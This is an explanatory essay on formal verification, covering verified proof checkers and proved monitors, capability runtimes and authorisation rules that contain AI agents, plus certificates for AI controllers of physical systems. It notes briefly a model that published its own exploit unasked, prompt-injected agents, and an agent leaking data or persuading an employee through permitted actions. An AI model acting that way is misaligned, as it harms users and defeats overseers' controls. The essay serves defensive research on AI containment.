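In 2006, John Harrison made an early attempt to verify the proof checker HOL Light. According to *Metamath Zero* (2019), he described HOL Light's core in HOL Light itself and proved that its rules lead only to true statements. He did not verify the OCaml code, and he translated it into HOL Light without proving the translation correct. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains one danger this left open. In the OCaml of the time, a program could change a piece of text after creating it, so someone could prove a harmless theorem and then edit it to state something else.

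Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, closes these gaps. It is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a language related to OCaml but with a precise mathematical definition. The proof about it has three parts:

1. The rules of higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses, lead only to statements that are true in a set-theoretic model.
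2. Candle's code makes theorems only by those rules.
3. The CakeML compiler turns that code into machine code that behaves the same way.

Together these show that every theorem the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. Unlike with HOL Light, users don't need to trust an ordinary compiler.

Candle's correctness proof is in HOL4, a separate proof assistant, so users have to trust HOL4's checker, as well as the model of the processor and an assumption about set theory. An error in HOL4 would matter only if it happened to hide an error in Candle, which is much less likely than an error in either one alone. Using Candle to check its own proof would add little, because a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness.

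Candle can't check proofs written for Lean or Rocq, which use different logics. Of the main proofs described so far, it is most relevant to those Amazon wrote in HOL Light.

### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

Rocq's logic is more complicated than HOL Light's. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a project, now called MetaRocq, to verify a checker for it. The team wrote a formal definition of Rocq's logic and a new checker, and proved that the checker accepts exactly what the definition allows. They also verified a procedure that strips the proofs out of a Rocq program and leaves only the part that has to run.

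The checker covers a logic "very close" to Rocq's, according to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023). MetaRocq also assumes *normalisation*, meaning that every calculation in the logic eventually ends. The team discovered an error in Rocq while working on the proof.

Lean4Lean is both an independent checker and an unfinished verification project. Carneiro has proved its four central functions correct, assuming some conjectures about Lean's logic, one of which is that an expression has essentially only one type. He had published a pen-and-paper proof of that conjecture, but found a mistake when he tried to formalise it.

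His proofs don't yet cover the step that adds a new definition to Lean's library, or inductive types, a large family that includes lists and trees. The Collatz error concerned inductive types, so it did not contradict Lean4Lean's proofs, and they gave no protection against it.

The verification has already exposed an error in Lean. Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression, which records, among other things, whether the expression contains variables. Carneiro couldn't prove that this summary was always right, and worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploit. An expression nested about 16.8 million levels deep made part of a summary overflow. Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value 0, which meant that there were no variables. The checker could then treat two different expressions as equal because it overlooked the variables in which they differed. Testing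 would probably have missed the error, because nobody writes such expressions by hand.

### The limit from Gödel's theorem

Even a finished MetaRocq or Lean4Lean would need an assumption. A complete soundness proof for Lean would show that everything provable in Lean is true. Since `False` is not true, it would follow that Lean's logic is *consistent*, meaning that it contains no proof of `False`. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with the usual rules of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The argument, in outline, is:

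1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system."
2. If the system proved G, it could also confirm that this proof exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G.
3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if this system is consistent, G has no proof", and "G has no proof" is G.
4. If the system also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G. By step 2, only an inconsistent system does that.

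A soundness proof therefore has to use a stronger system or an extra assumption. MetaRocq's extra assumption is normalisation, which implies that Rocq's logic is consistent. *HOL in HOL* (2026) treats higher-order logic with and without the axiom that infinitely many things exist, and uses a universe from set theory to prove the version with the axiom consistent. Carneiro's earlier work on Lean assumed the standard axioms of set theory, plus certain very large infinite sets whose existence those axioms can't prove.

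Proving that the stronger system is consistent would require a still stronger system, and so on. This is little cause for worry in practice, because mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction. A consistency proof from within a system would add little anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

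Most of the documented errors were also in the programs rather than the logic they implement. The Collatz error, for example, did not come from a fault in Lean's logic. Three of Rocq's 49 fixed entries do concern axioms that contradicted the logic, but a library or user had added those axioms. Proving that a program follows the rules of its logic would prevent most of the errors on these lists, and Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

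### What remains in the trusted computing base

After developers fix a soundness error in a proof checker, anyone can rerun the checker on old proofs, and those that did not rely on the error will still pass. According to the Lean Language Reference, only deliberately constructed input could trigger the three September errors, and they did not affect people who only check their own ordinary code. People who accept proofs from an AI or from strangers might receive such input.

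They also depend on software around the checker. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers, and since September it has required version 6.3.0 or later because bugs in older versions could lead to false theorems. Candle's proof removes the need to trust the compiler, but Lean's standard checker still depends on the C++ compiler. Every checker depends on a processor and memory that work as documented. Checking the proof on a second machine, preferably of a different make, helps catch hardware faults.

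We also have to trust the program that displays the proof checker's result. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few nonsensical lines with Lean's blue check marks beside them. Someone who looked only at the screen would have seen a checked proof of the theorem. The security company had found the fault, in a function that cuts pieces out of text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The company stressed that the proof checker itself was sound in this case.

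## Proved limits on what AI agents can do

Nobody has to trust an AI system that writes proofs, because a proof checker examines everything it submits. Similar checks can limit AI agents. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and the surrounding software carries them out. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will choose well, but the surrounding software is ordinary code, and a proof about that code can limit what the agent does regardless of what the model chooses.

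The Coalition for Secure AI advises security teams to treat an agent as an insider threat, whatever its intentions. It mentions a model that published details of its own exploit without being asked.

ARIA's call for proposals describes two components of this kind. One is an output path in which all text, tool calls and commands to machines must pass a fixed sequence of checks before leaving the system. The other is a runtime (the software in which agents run) that limits each agent to the permissions it has been given. For both, ARIA assumes that the AI itself may act as the attacker, for instance after prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains instructions from someone else. Neither component needs a model of the physical world, unlike the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan.

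### The reference monitor

Both components are forms of a reference monitor, which stands between programs and the resources they want to use and allows or denies each request. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force and set three requirements:

- **Always invoked.** No request reaches a resource without passing through the monitor.
- **Tamperproof.** The programs it controls cannot change the monitor or its rules.
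- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test all of it.

An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never delete files", is not a reference monitor. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the model receives the instruction in the same input as the untrusted data that the instruction is supposed to control, so the data can override it. A second language model that supervises the first is outside the agent, but it still reads text that the agent controls, and it is much too large to verify. A proved monitor therefore has to apply fairly simple rules.

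Some rules depend on what has happened before. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call, works out what state the call would lead to, and lets it run only if the policy allows that state. Suppose an agent may spend £100 a day and has spent £70. If it tries to spend another £40, the monitor blocks the payment because the total would reach £110, and the recorded total stays at £70.

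### An agent with two permissions

Suppose an agent may read folder A and send messages to address B, and may do nothing else. In Lean, the design of a monitor for this agent and a proof about it take only a few lines:

```
inductive Action
  | read (folder : String)
  | send (address : String) (text : String)

def allowed : Action → Bool
  | .read folder => folder == "A"
  | .send address _ => address == "B"

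def run (requests : List Action) : List Action :=
  requests.filter allowed

theorem only_allowed (requests : List Action) :
    ∀ a ∈ run requests, allowed a = true := by
  intro a h
  exact (List.mem_filter.mp h).2
```

`Action` lists the kinds of request an agent can make, and `allowed` accepts only reading A and sending to B. The monitor, `run`, goes through the requests in order and keeps the accepted ones. The theorem states that for every list of requests, the monitor keeps only actions that `allowed` accepts.

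The code does not describe the AI. A real agent chooses each request after seeing the results of earlier ones, but its requests still form a list, and the theorem covers every list. The theorem therefore holds however capable the model is. seL4's proof treats the programs running on the kernel the same way.

Like the midpoint theorem about `Nat`, this theorem is only about a design. It also doesn't rule out other ways for the agent to reach its files.

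### A proof about an agent framework

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a theorem of this kind about PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They believe it is the first such proof about any agent framework. They represented the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to hold for every action the procedure could return. They proved that an abstract model of the framework obeys the safety policy for every sequence of actions. They then proved, as was done for seL4, that a more detailed model refines the abstract one, so the detailed model obeys the policy too.

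A further proof connects the detailed model to executable Dafny code, which Dafny's compiler translates into Python.

To conclude anything about the outside world, Moon and Varshney have to assume *effect exclusivity*, which means that the agent can affect the world only through the actions that the framework declares. The proof doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so they also recommend running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox. Users have to trust the policy, Dafny and a small piece of connecting code, but not the AI model, its training or its prompt.

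The value of the guarantee depends on how precisely the framework describes its actions. If one action is "run this command", harmless and destructive commands are the same kind of action, and the policy has to distinguish them by their text. It is much easier to write a useful policy for a framework that has separate actions for reading a file and sending a message, but such a framework can do less.

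An AI pipeline wrote both the specification and the proof, which risks weak specifications like those the CLEVER audit found. Moon and Varshney therefore restricted the information given to the part that derives the safety properties, so that it could not produce properties that hold trivially. Automatic checks also reject specifications that are vacuous or fail to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

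Moon and Varshney say that sandboxes have only empirical support, whereas their own guarantee is universal. They are right about the common sandboxes they name, such as Docker, but the isolation that seL4 provides is backed by proof.

### Object capabilities

The agent with two permissions always has the same two. Agents in practice may receive new permissions, give some to other agents, or write and run their own programs, so a proof has to cover how permissions spread.

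Most operating systems grant permissions according to who is using the computer. A program started by an employee can usually open every file that the employee can, even if its task requires only one. Security researchers call this ambient authority. If an agent has it, a single misleading document could lead the agent to use any of the employee's permissions in ways that harm them.

The object-capability discipline removes ambient authority and has agents use capabilities instead, as programs on seL4 do. ARIA's specification has four parts:

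- An agent has no permissions except those its capabilities give it.
- No program can forge a capability.
- A holder can pass a capability on, either whole or in a weaker form. For example, an agent that may read folder A can give another agent permission to read one file in it.
- The capabilities account for all authority. If someone draws an arrow from each agent to everything it holds a capability for, no agent can affect anything by a route that is missing from the drawing.

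The theorem for ARIA's runtime would be that, whatever the agents do, each acts only through capabilities it holds, and any program or agent it starts has only the authority it was given. Proving this means showing that the drawing is accurate at the start and that every runtime operation keeps it accurate.

The drawing also shows which permissions an agent could acquire later. Suppose agent 1 can read folder A, agent 2 can send messages to B, and the two can exchange capabilities. Neither can do both at the start, but either could give its capability to the other. The proof therefore limits the two agents together to reading A and sending to B. To keep the two permissions separate, a designer has to remove the connection between the agents.

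Engineers can already use a language called capDL to describe which program holds which capability on the seL4 kernel, and to work out what each program could gain access to. But the kernel has no representation of actions such as sending an email or pressing a button on a web page. ARIA considers the main missing piece to be a small verified broker that would sit above the kernel and handle tools, files, network connections and screens.

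ARIA has not yet published a theorem from its funded work on containing AI agents. Its separate Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50m to help agents coordinate securely. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work in that programme on sandboxes in trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that shield a program from other software on the same machine. Users of these sandboxes have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

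### What B can learn about folder A

The theorem about the two permissions doesn't rule out the agent reading A and sending its contents to B, because both actions are allowed and the monitor considers each one separately. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, lists leaks from combined actions among its main threats. It requires such systems to record the session so that they can judge each action in light of earlier ones.

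The property that would exclude this leak is *noninterference*. seL4's confidentiality theorem is a version of it. For this agent, it requires:

*For any two versions x and y of A's contents, and any way the agent might behave, B receives the same messages when A contains x as when it contains y.*

The monitor can achieve this by blocking every message to B once the agent has read A. The proof compares two runs that are identical, including the model's random choices, except that A contains x in one and y in the other. Until the agent reads A, it has received the same information in both runs, so it sends B the same messages. After that, B receives none. The block must last as long as the agent keeps anything it learned from A, because otherwise the agent could pass that information to B later.

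*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that could apply the rule. The agent starts with a set of tools, may gain more when it receives trusted input, and loses certain tools when it reads something untrusted. The monitor is meant to limit what hidden instructions can make an agent do, but it also keeps A's contents from B if A counts as an untrusted source and sending is one of the tools the agent loses. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a policy language that can declare two permissions mutually exclusive, which would have a similar effect.

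The rule makes the agent much less useful. It can no longer send B a summary of A, and it can't even send an unrelated "good morning" after looking in the folder. Blocking the greeting may be unnecessary, but the monitor can't check whether it is. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor which just observes a program as it runs can enforce only rules that can be checked from that one run. Noninterference compares two runs, and the monitor can observe "good morning" but not what the agent would have written if A had contained something else. It therefore has to block more than noninterference requires.

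Designers can recover some usefulness by letting B learn a little:

| Rule | What B can learn about A | A task the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| read and send freely | everything | none |
| no messages to B after reading A | nothing | sending B a summary |
| after reading A, exactly one of four fixed replies, at a fixed time | at most 2 bits | sending B the total of the invoices in A |
| after reading A, a person approves each message | whatever that person lets through | anything that can't wait for approval |

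Two bits are enough to distinguish four cases, such as "paid", "unpaid", "disputed" and "not found". An agent that may answer a thousand such questions can send up to 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text. Limiting the size of each message therefore does little to restrict what the agent can send unless the number of messages is also limited.

Another approach is to track where each piece of data came from. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses one language model to turn the user's request into a program and another, which has no tools, to read untrusted data. As the program runs, CaMeL records the origin of each value and checks that origin before a tool uses the value. A message that contains nothing from A can still go to B. In its creators' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo, a set of office-type tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

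That is a modest loss, but Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL assumes the user's own request is trustworthy, does not cover side channels, and runs more slowly because it needs two models. They suggest adding a formally verified intermediate language.

### Cedar and other authorisation languages

A monitor needs rules, and an authorisation language lets people write them separately from the program that applies them. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is the best-known one with machine-checked proofs. The first permission in the folder example could look like this in Cedar:

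```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"A"
);
```

Amazon uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, to allow or deny tool calls. Cedar's developers have proved in Lean that it denies a request unless some "permit" rule applies, and that any "forbid" rule that applies overrides every "permit". These theorems are about a Lean model of Cedar, but customers run a version written in Rust. The developers compare the two on large numbers of random inputs.

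Cedar only decides whether to allow a request. Other software has to send it every request and enforce the decision, so Cedar's proofs do not establish that the monitor is always invoked. Cedar also decides each request from the information that comes with it. To block messages after the agent has read A, the surrounding software has to record that the agent read A and pass that information to Cedar with each later request.

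*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for rules that depend on earlier events. Its core runs alongside the agent and is written in Lean, with proofs about the code. Before a tool runs, the core checks the call against the state of the task and deducts any limited permission the call uses, such as a one-time approval. A tool's reply cannot rewrite the rules. Users still have to trust the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data comes from, and the tools themselves.

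In these systems, whoever writes the rules must make sure that every action the rules allow is safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) moves this work to the agent, which must attach a proof to each tool call, as Necula proposed for programs. The proof must show that the call satisfies an agreed contract in every situation consistent with what the agent knows and for every result the tool might produce.

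In the budget example, suppose the agent last saw a total of £70, and another agent could spend up to £20 before the first agent's payment goes through. The total might then be anything from £70 to £90. Only a payment of £10 or less keeps the total within £100 in every case, so no larger payment has a valid proof. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of each tool, which is easy to write for a payment account but much harder for a web browser.

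### Checking every output

The theorem for ARIA's output path would be:

*If an output leaves the system, it has first passed every required check, in the required order.*

ARIA calls the claim that no output can bypass a chain of checks structural, meaning that it concerns the route an output takes. A semantic claim would be that the checks judge the output correctly. Products such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI already run chains of checks, but according to ARIA they have no proof of the structural claim.

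Such a theorem needs a careful definition of "output". If the second check removes a name from a message, the first check has not approved the edited version, so the specification has to state whether that version must go through the first check again. Chat systems also normally show a reply while the model is still writing it. A check that needs the whole reply delays it until the model has finished, which takes ten seconds for 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second.

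Suppose, using invented figures, that a check catches 99% of harmful outputs, but 5% of outputs bypass it through a forgotten route. Of 10,000 harmful outputs, 500 bypass the check and it misses 95 of the other 9,500, so 595 get out. If developers close the forgotten route and prove that no others exist, the check still misses 100. Further proofs about the route can't reduce that number, because the check wrongly classifies those outputs as harmless. An attacker who keeps trying could get more than 1 in 100 harmful outputs past the check.

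For some checks, such as "the address is B" and "the total is at most £100", developers can prove both the route and the judgement, because the checks have exact definitions. "This message is not deceptive" has no such definition, and Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and deception outside what their method can guarantee. Having a person review each message doesn't provide that guarantee either. Agenra's core verifies that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

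An agent can also do harm using only permitted actions. If B belongs to an employee who can make payments, a persuasive message from the agent might lead that employee to make a payment that the agent could not. The monitor would have worked as proved, because the employee's permissions are not among the agent's capabilities. Services that the agent calls raise a similar problem. *Agentao* (2026), which describes an agent runtime without formal proofs, acknowledges that the runtime cannot guarantee what an external service does after the runtime has authorised a request.

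Giving the agent fewer permissions reduces both risks. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, and the first is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. In the folder example, an agent that only has to report whether an invoice is paid could choose between two fixed replies instead of writing its own text. It could still give the wrong answer, but it would have far less opportunity to persuade the employee to do anything.

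## AI control of physical systems: guarantees relative to a model

A monitor can check whether a payment keeps an agent within £100 by adding up numbers the software records. It can't use the same method to predict how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin or how a power grid will respond to a fallen line. To prove that an AI controls such a system safely, someone must first write a world model.

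The makers of an insulin pump could prove that its software never delivers more than a set dose per hour, whatever the sensor reports. That theorem is about a program, whereas a theorem that the patient's blood sugar stays in a healthy range would also need a model of how this patient's body responds to insulin, which changes with meals, exercise and illness. The second theorem is closer to what the patient wants, but it is much harder to prove.

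ARIA's programme discussed power grids more than any other target. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that grid operators pay heavily for not knowing how close they are to a blackout. They keep spare power plants running and waste renewable energy, and Britain's operator spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. An AI could run the grid closer to its limits, but a mistake might black out a country. Dalrymple therefore wanted a proof that quantities such as voltage stay within bounds, and acknowledged that the proof would hold only while the real grid remained consistent with the model.

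### A proof about a cold store

Suppose a cold store for vaccines has to stay within 1 degree of its target temperature. Let x be the difference from the target now, and x' the difference a minute later. A simple controller removes a fifth of the difference every minute, while opened doors, sunshine and new deliveries add a disturbance w:

x' = 0.8x + w

The engineers assume that |w| is at most 0.1, so that no disturbance shifts the temperature by more than a tenth of a degree in a minute. They want to prove that if x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, it stays there. For any x in that range,

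|x'| ≤ 0.8|x| + |w| ≤ 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5

so the next value is in the range too. The same argument then applies to the value after that, and so on for as long as the store runs. It always stays at least half a degree inside its limits.

Now someone wedges the door open on a hot day, and w is 0.3 every minute. Starting from 0.5, the difference goes

0.5 → 0.7 → 0.86 → 0.988 → 1.0904

and at the fourth step the store is too warm. If the door stays open, the difference will approach 1.5 degrees, where the fifth that the controller removes equals the 0.3 that comes in. The proof was valid and is still valid. Its assumption was false, and no proof checker could have noticed, because the assumption is about a door.

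### Three kinds of certificate

The range from −0.5 to 0.5 is a simple certificate. Someone had to think of it, but one line of arithmetic confirms it. For more complicated systems, the certificate is usually a function that assigns a number to every state. ARIA considers such certificates promising for grids, because a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be intractable.

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles at its target. Like height in a bowl, it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and every step lowers it. For the cold store without disturbances, V(x) = x² qualifies because its next value is (0.8x)² = 0.64x².

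A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves a system never enters an unsafe state, even if the system never settles. Its value must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step may take it from zero or less to above zero. For the cold store, B(x) = |x| − 0.5 meets these conditions, and checking it takes the same calculation as before.

Both certificates need a firm limit on the disturbance, or no disturbance at all. When disturbances are random, engineers can use a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, such as a gambler's money in a casino. A gambler who arrives with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at £10 could expect to leave with more than £1. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*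 (2023) relies on a theorem of this kind. If a supermartingale is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, its starting value is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Suppose the engineers know only that w averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.03, and that each minute's disturbance is independent of the others. The store starts exactly at its target. With n minutes still to go, they can use

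V = x² + 0.0009n

Each minute the disturbance adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to x² on average, and the second term falls by the same amount. The controller can only make x² smaller, so V doesn't rise on average. The chance of reaching a limit is therefore at most 0.0009 × 100, or 9%, within 100 minutes and at most 90% within 1,000 minutes. After about 18.5 hours the bound passes 100% and is useless.

Nobody can prove a much better bound without knowing more about the disturbances, even though this one seems very weak for a store whose temperature normally moves by a few hundredths of a degree. The assumption also allows a store whose temperature stays constant except for a jolt of a whole degree, about once in 1,100 minutes, that takes it straight to a limit. That store would have an 8.6% chance of reaching a limit within 100 minutes.

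### Certificates proposed by neural networks

Guessing a certificate gets harder as systems get more complicated. Mathematicians have found stable systems with only two variables for which no polynomial is a Lyapunov function. Neural networks can represent many more shapes than polynomials of a fixed size, and *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to use them to find Lyapunov functions. A network produces a candidate function, and an SMT solver, the kind of program Dafny uses to fill in routine steps, searches for a state where the function breaks one of the conditions. If the solver finds such a state, the method adds it to the training data and retrains the network. If the solver proves that none exists, the function is a certificate.

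The same loop can find the range for the cold store. Suppose the learner first proposes −0.3 to 0.3. The solver returns the counterexample x = 0.3 and w = 0.1, which lead to 0.34, outside the range. The learner then tries −0.4 to 0.4 and gets a counterexample that leads to 0.42, again outside the range. When it tries −0.5 to 0.5, there is no counterexample and the search ends.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020) explains that the learner uses only a finite number of points, while the solver covers the whole continuous range. Nobody needs to trust the learner, because the solver checks its output, just as Lean checks proofs written by an AI. Language models can also take the learner's place, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines them with SMT solvers and Lean as checkers.

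When the controller is also a neural network, the solver has to analyze both networks together over every state. Dividing each variable's range into 100 pieces would give 10,000 combinations for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Practical methods rule out large regions at once, but *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) still describes exact verification as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

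There doesn't seem to be an agreed record for the largest neural controller anyone has certified, but the test systems in recent papers are small. An inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, has a state of just two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) used one with random disturbances as an example. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still used a pendulum, along with a path-following system, to compare how many starting states different methods can certify.

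A grid consists of many systems that affect one another. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (January 2026) reports that no earlier certified neural controllers were known to guarantee safety and stability in large systems of this type when the parts cooperate. Fleets of AI agents like those that wrote the proofs about Signal's code might change this quickly, since searching for a certificate is the sort of work they are good at, but they would not make the model of the grid more accurate.

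### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A designer can also leave the neural network unverified. Suppose the owner of the cold store wants an AI to save money by cooling more when electricity is cheap and letting the store warm up a little when electricity is expensive. The AI is far too large to verify, so the owner keeps the old controller as a backup and puts a monitor between the AI and the cooling equipment.

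Every minute the AI proposes an action, and the monitor calculates the difference p that the action would produce without any disturbance. If |p| is at most 0.9, the monitor allows the action. The disturbance can add at most 0.1, so the resulting difference is at most 1. If |p| is larger, the backup takes over for that minute. From anywhere within the limits, the backup produces a difference of at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. In both cases the store ends the minute within its limits, so it never leaves them, whatever the AI proposes.

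Like the theorem for the agent with two permissions, this theorem is about the monitor and holds for every sequence of requests. But this monitor also needs the equation for the store's temperature and the limit on w.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design like this, called black-box simplex. The monitor only has to check, over a horizon as short as two steps, that the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than predict what the AI will do over the next year.

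The check is harder for a power grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) puts a safety shield of this general kind around a learned grid controller. According to the paper, methods with theoretical guarantees are difficult to apply directly, partly because grid operators choose among discrete combinations of actions. For example, twenty lines that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations.

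The monitor can also check the assumptions. When the door was wedged open, the model predicted 0.4 after the first minute and the thermometer read 0.7, so w must have been 0.3. The monitor can therefore detect the false assumption three minutes before the store gets too warm. If it can switch on an emergency cooler that removes half the difference every minute, the difference falls from 0.7 to 0.65, then 0.625, and levels off at 0.6 with the door still open.

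The emergency cooler can keep the store within its limits only under its own assumption that |w| is at most 0.5. A sudden disturbance of 0.8 would take the store from 0.5 to 1.2 in one minute, before the monitor had detected anything wrong. The monitor also depends on accurate thermometer readings, so an attacker who can falsify them can hide the open door.

Assumptions about randomness are harder to monitor, because a single large disturbance may occur by chance even when the assumption holds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem.

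The guarantee depends on having a safe backup. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, and a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing while it switches controllers.

### What ARIA's physical projects achieved

By April 2025 ARIA was funding nine teams to apply its methods in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of the nine, SAGEflex, worked on home batteries, heat pumps and other small devices that could help balance the grid. Researchers had already built AI systems to coordinate such devices, but grid operators had not adopted them because they lacked safety guarantees.

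SAGEflex's main published result comes from a simulation. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 neural networks to run 1,000 homes on a standard model of a local grid. Each home has one battery, heat pump or generator. The networks don't communicate, and each has a single hidden layer of 16 units. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Over a test month, the homes' costs were about 12% lower than in a naive baseline where batteries sit idle, heat pumps hold a constant temperature and generators always run at full power.

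The voltage did not stay within its limits of 5% either side of the nominal value. On one test day, networks trained without accounting for the limits pushed it to 8.6% above nominal. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for violations during training, which lowered the peak to just under 6% and raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724. A gatekeeper enforcing the 5% limit would still have to reject these networks, because the violation in simulation means that no valid certificate for them can exist.

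These networks are tiny, with about 160 parameters each. They would be hard to certify mostly because of the grid, where each home's actions change the voltage for the others.

The *ARIA SAGEflex* page of PSAL Oxford, the laboratory that led the project, lists one other key output, a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting how much power their processors use. The project also aimed to make its software work with ARIA's gatekeeper, but the page does not list this as an output.

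For a study of pharmaceutical supply chains, the start-up HASH held more than a hundred interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals from more than 40 companies. In ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, it describes six possible uses of AI. In one, an AI would predict that a shipment is about to get too warm and reroute it. A safety rule for this system is that it must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach. Somebody has to decide what to compare each action with, because if a lorry breaks down in the heat, every option may be riskier than the original plan.

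Most of the obstacles HASH found concern the world model. Some data never leave the factory machine that recorded them. Experienced planners base important decisions on knowledge that nobody has written down, and suppliers may refuse to share what they know. HASH generated artificial data to build prototypes without waiting for companies' records. For decisions about factory capacity five to ten years ahead, it expects to offer only probability estimates that depend on the assumptions.

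The report also quotes large benefits, such as 30% fewer rejected batches of medicine, but these are consultants' estimates for related methods. HASH planned pilots for 2026. In a May post about its work for ARIA, the company wrote that it was developing and testing systems with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms, but it gave no results.

Some work on physical systems continues. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page lists a project with AstraZeneca as running until November 2027. Dalrymple describes AstraZeneca's part of the programme as a mathematical framework for simulating how medicines are made. When ARIA turned to cybersecurity and dropped its second round of physical projects, it said it might extend the work of a few first-round teams.

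Neither SAGEflex nor HASH has reported an AI that controls a real physical system under a machine-checked guarantee. This is only weak evidence that the idea can't work, because these were first-round projects and ARIA cancelled the planned next stage. The lack of such a result also suggests that building the model takes a large share of the effort.

### Dickson's objection

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world are unattainable, and that guarantees are possible, at best, for rough approximations over short periods. Ammann quotes his main points in her reply.

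His first point is that a proof concerns a model, and models of the world are "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". In his example, NASA's Perseverance lander, engineers had a guarantee that the software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely on Mars, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

He also argues that a prediction needs more detailed data about the starting state of everything relevant than anyone can collect. Some of the dangers people most want to rule out involve living things. The harm a DNA sequence can do depends on its effects inside a body, and the safety of a self-driving car depends on what the people around it decide to do.

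Dickson accepts using formal models to get very rough estimates of failure rates, but he objects to what he sees as a promise that complex AI systems in the physical world will have a failure rate of zero.

### Ammann's reply: cautious models and limited claims

Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that an inexact model is enough if it is *sound*, meaning that whatever it rules out doesn't happen. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. The starting data can be inexact too. The proof about the cold store requires only that x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, which a cheap thermometer can establish.

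She also argues that a proof can guarantee a limit on a nonzero failure rate, not just estimate it. For example, it can establish that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. If a proof can't cover the distant future, operators can run a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

In the cold store, the engineers can allow |w| up to 0.2, twice the largest disturbance they expect, and still prove that x stays between −1 and 1, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1. This uses up the whole safety margin, so a more cautious model would require a stronger cooler. With the current cooler, no proof exists for |w| up to 0.3, since the open door is a counterexample.

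Cautious assumptions about how people move soon force a car to drive slowly. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 metres from a car's path and could run at 3 metres per second. A cautious model must assume that the pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. In that time, hard braking reduces the car's speed by about 4 metres per second. A car that must always be able to stop first can therefore pass the pedestrian at no more than 14 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. Human drivers go much faster because they expect people to stay on the pavement, an assumption that is usually true but can't be proved.

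Biology is harder still because there is often no known limit on the harm a new DNA sequence could do. A sound model would therefore have to reject nearly every new sequence.

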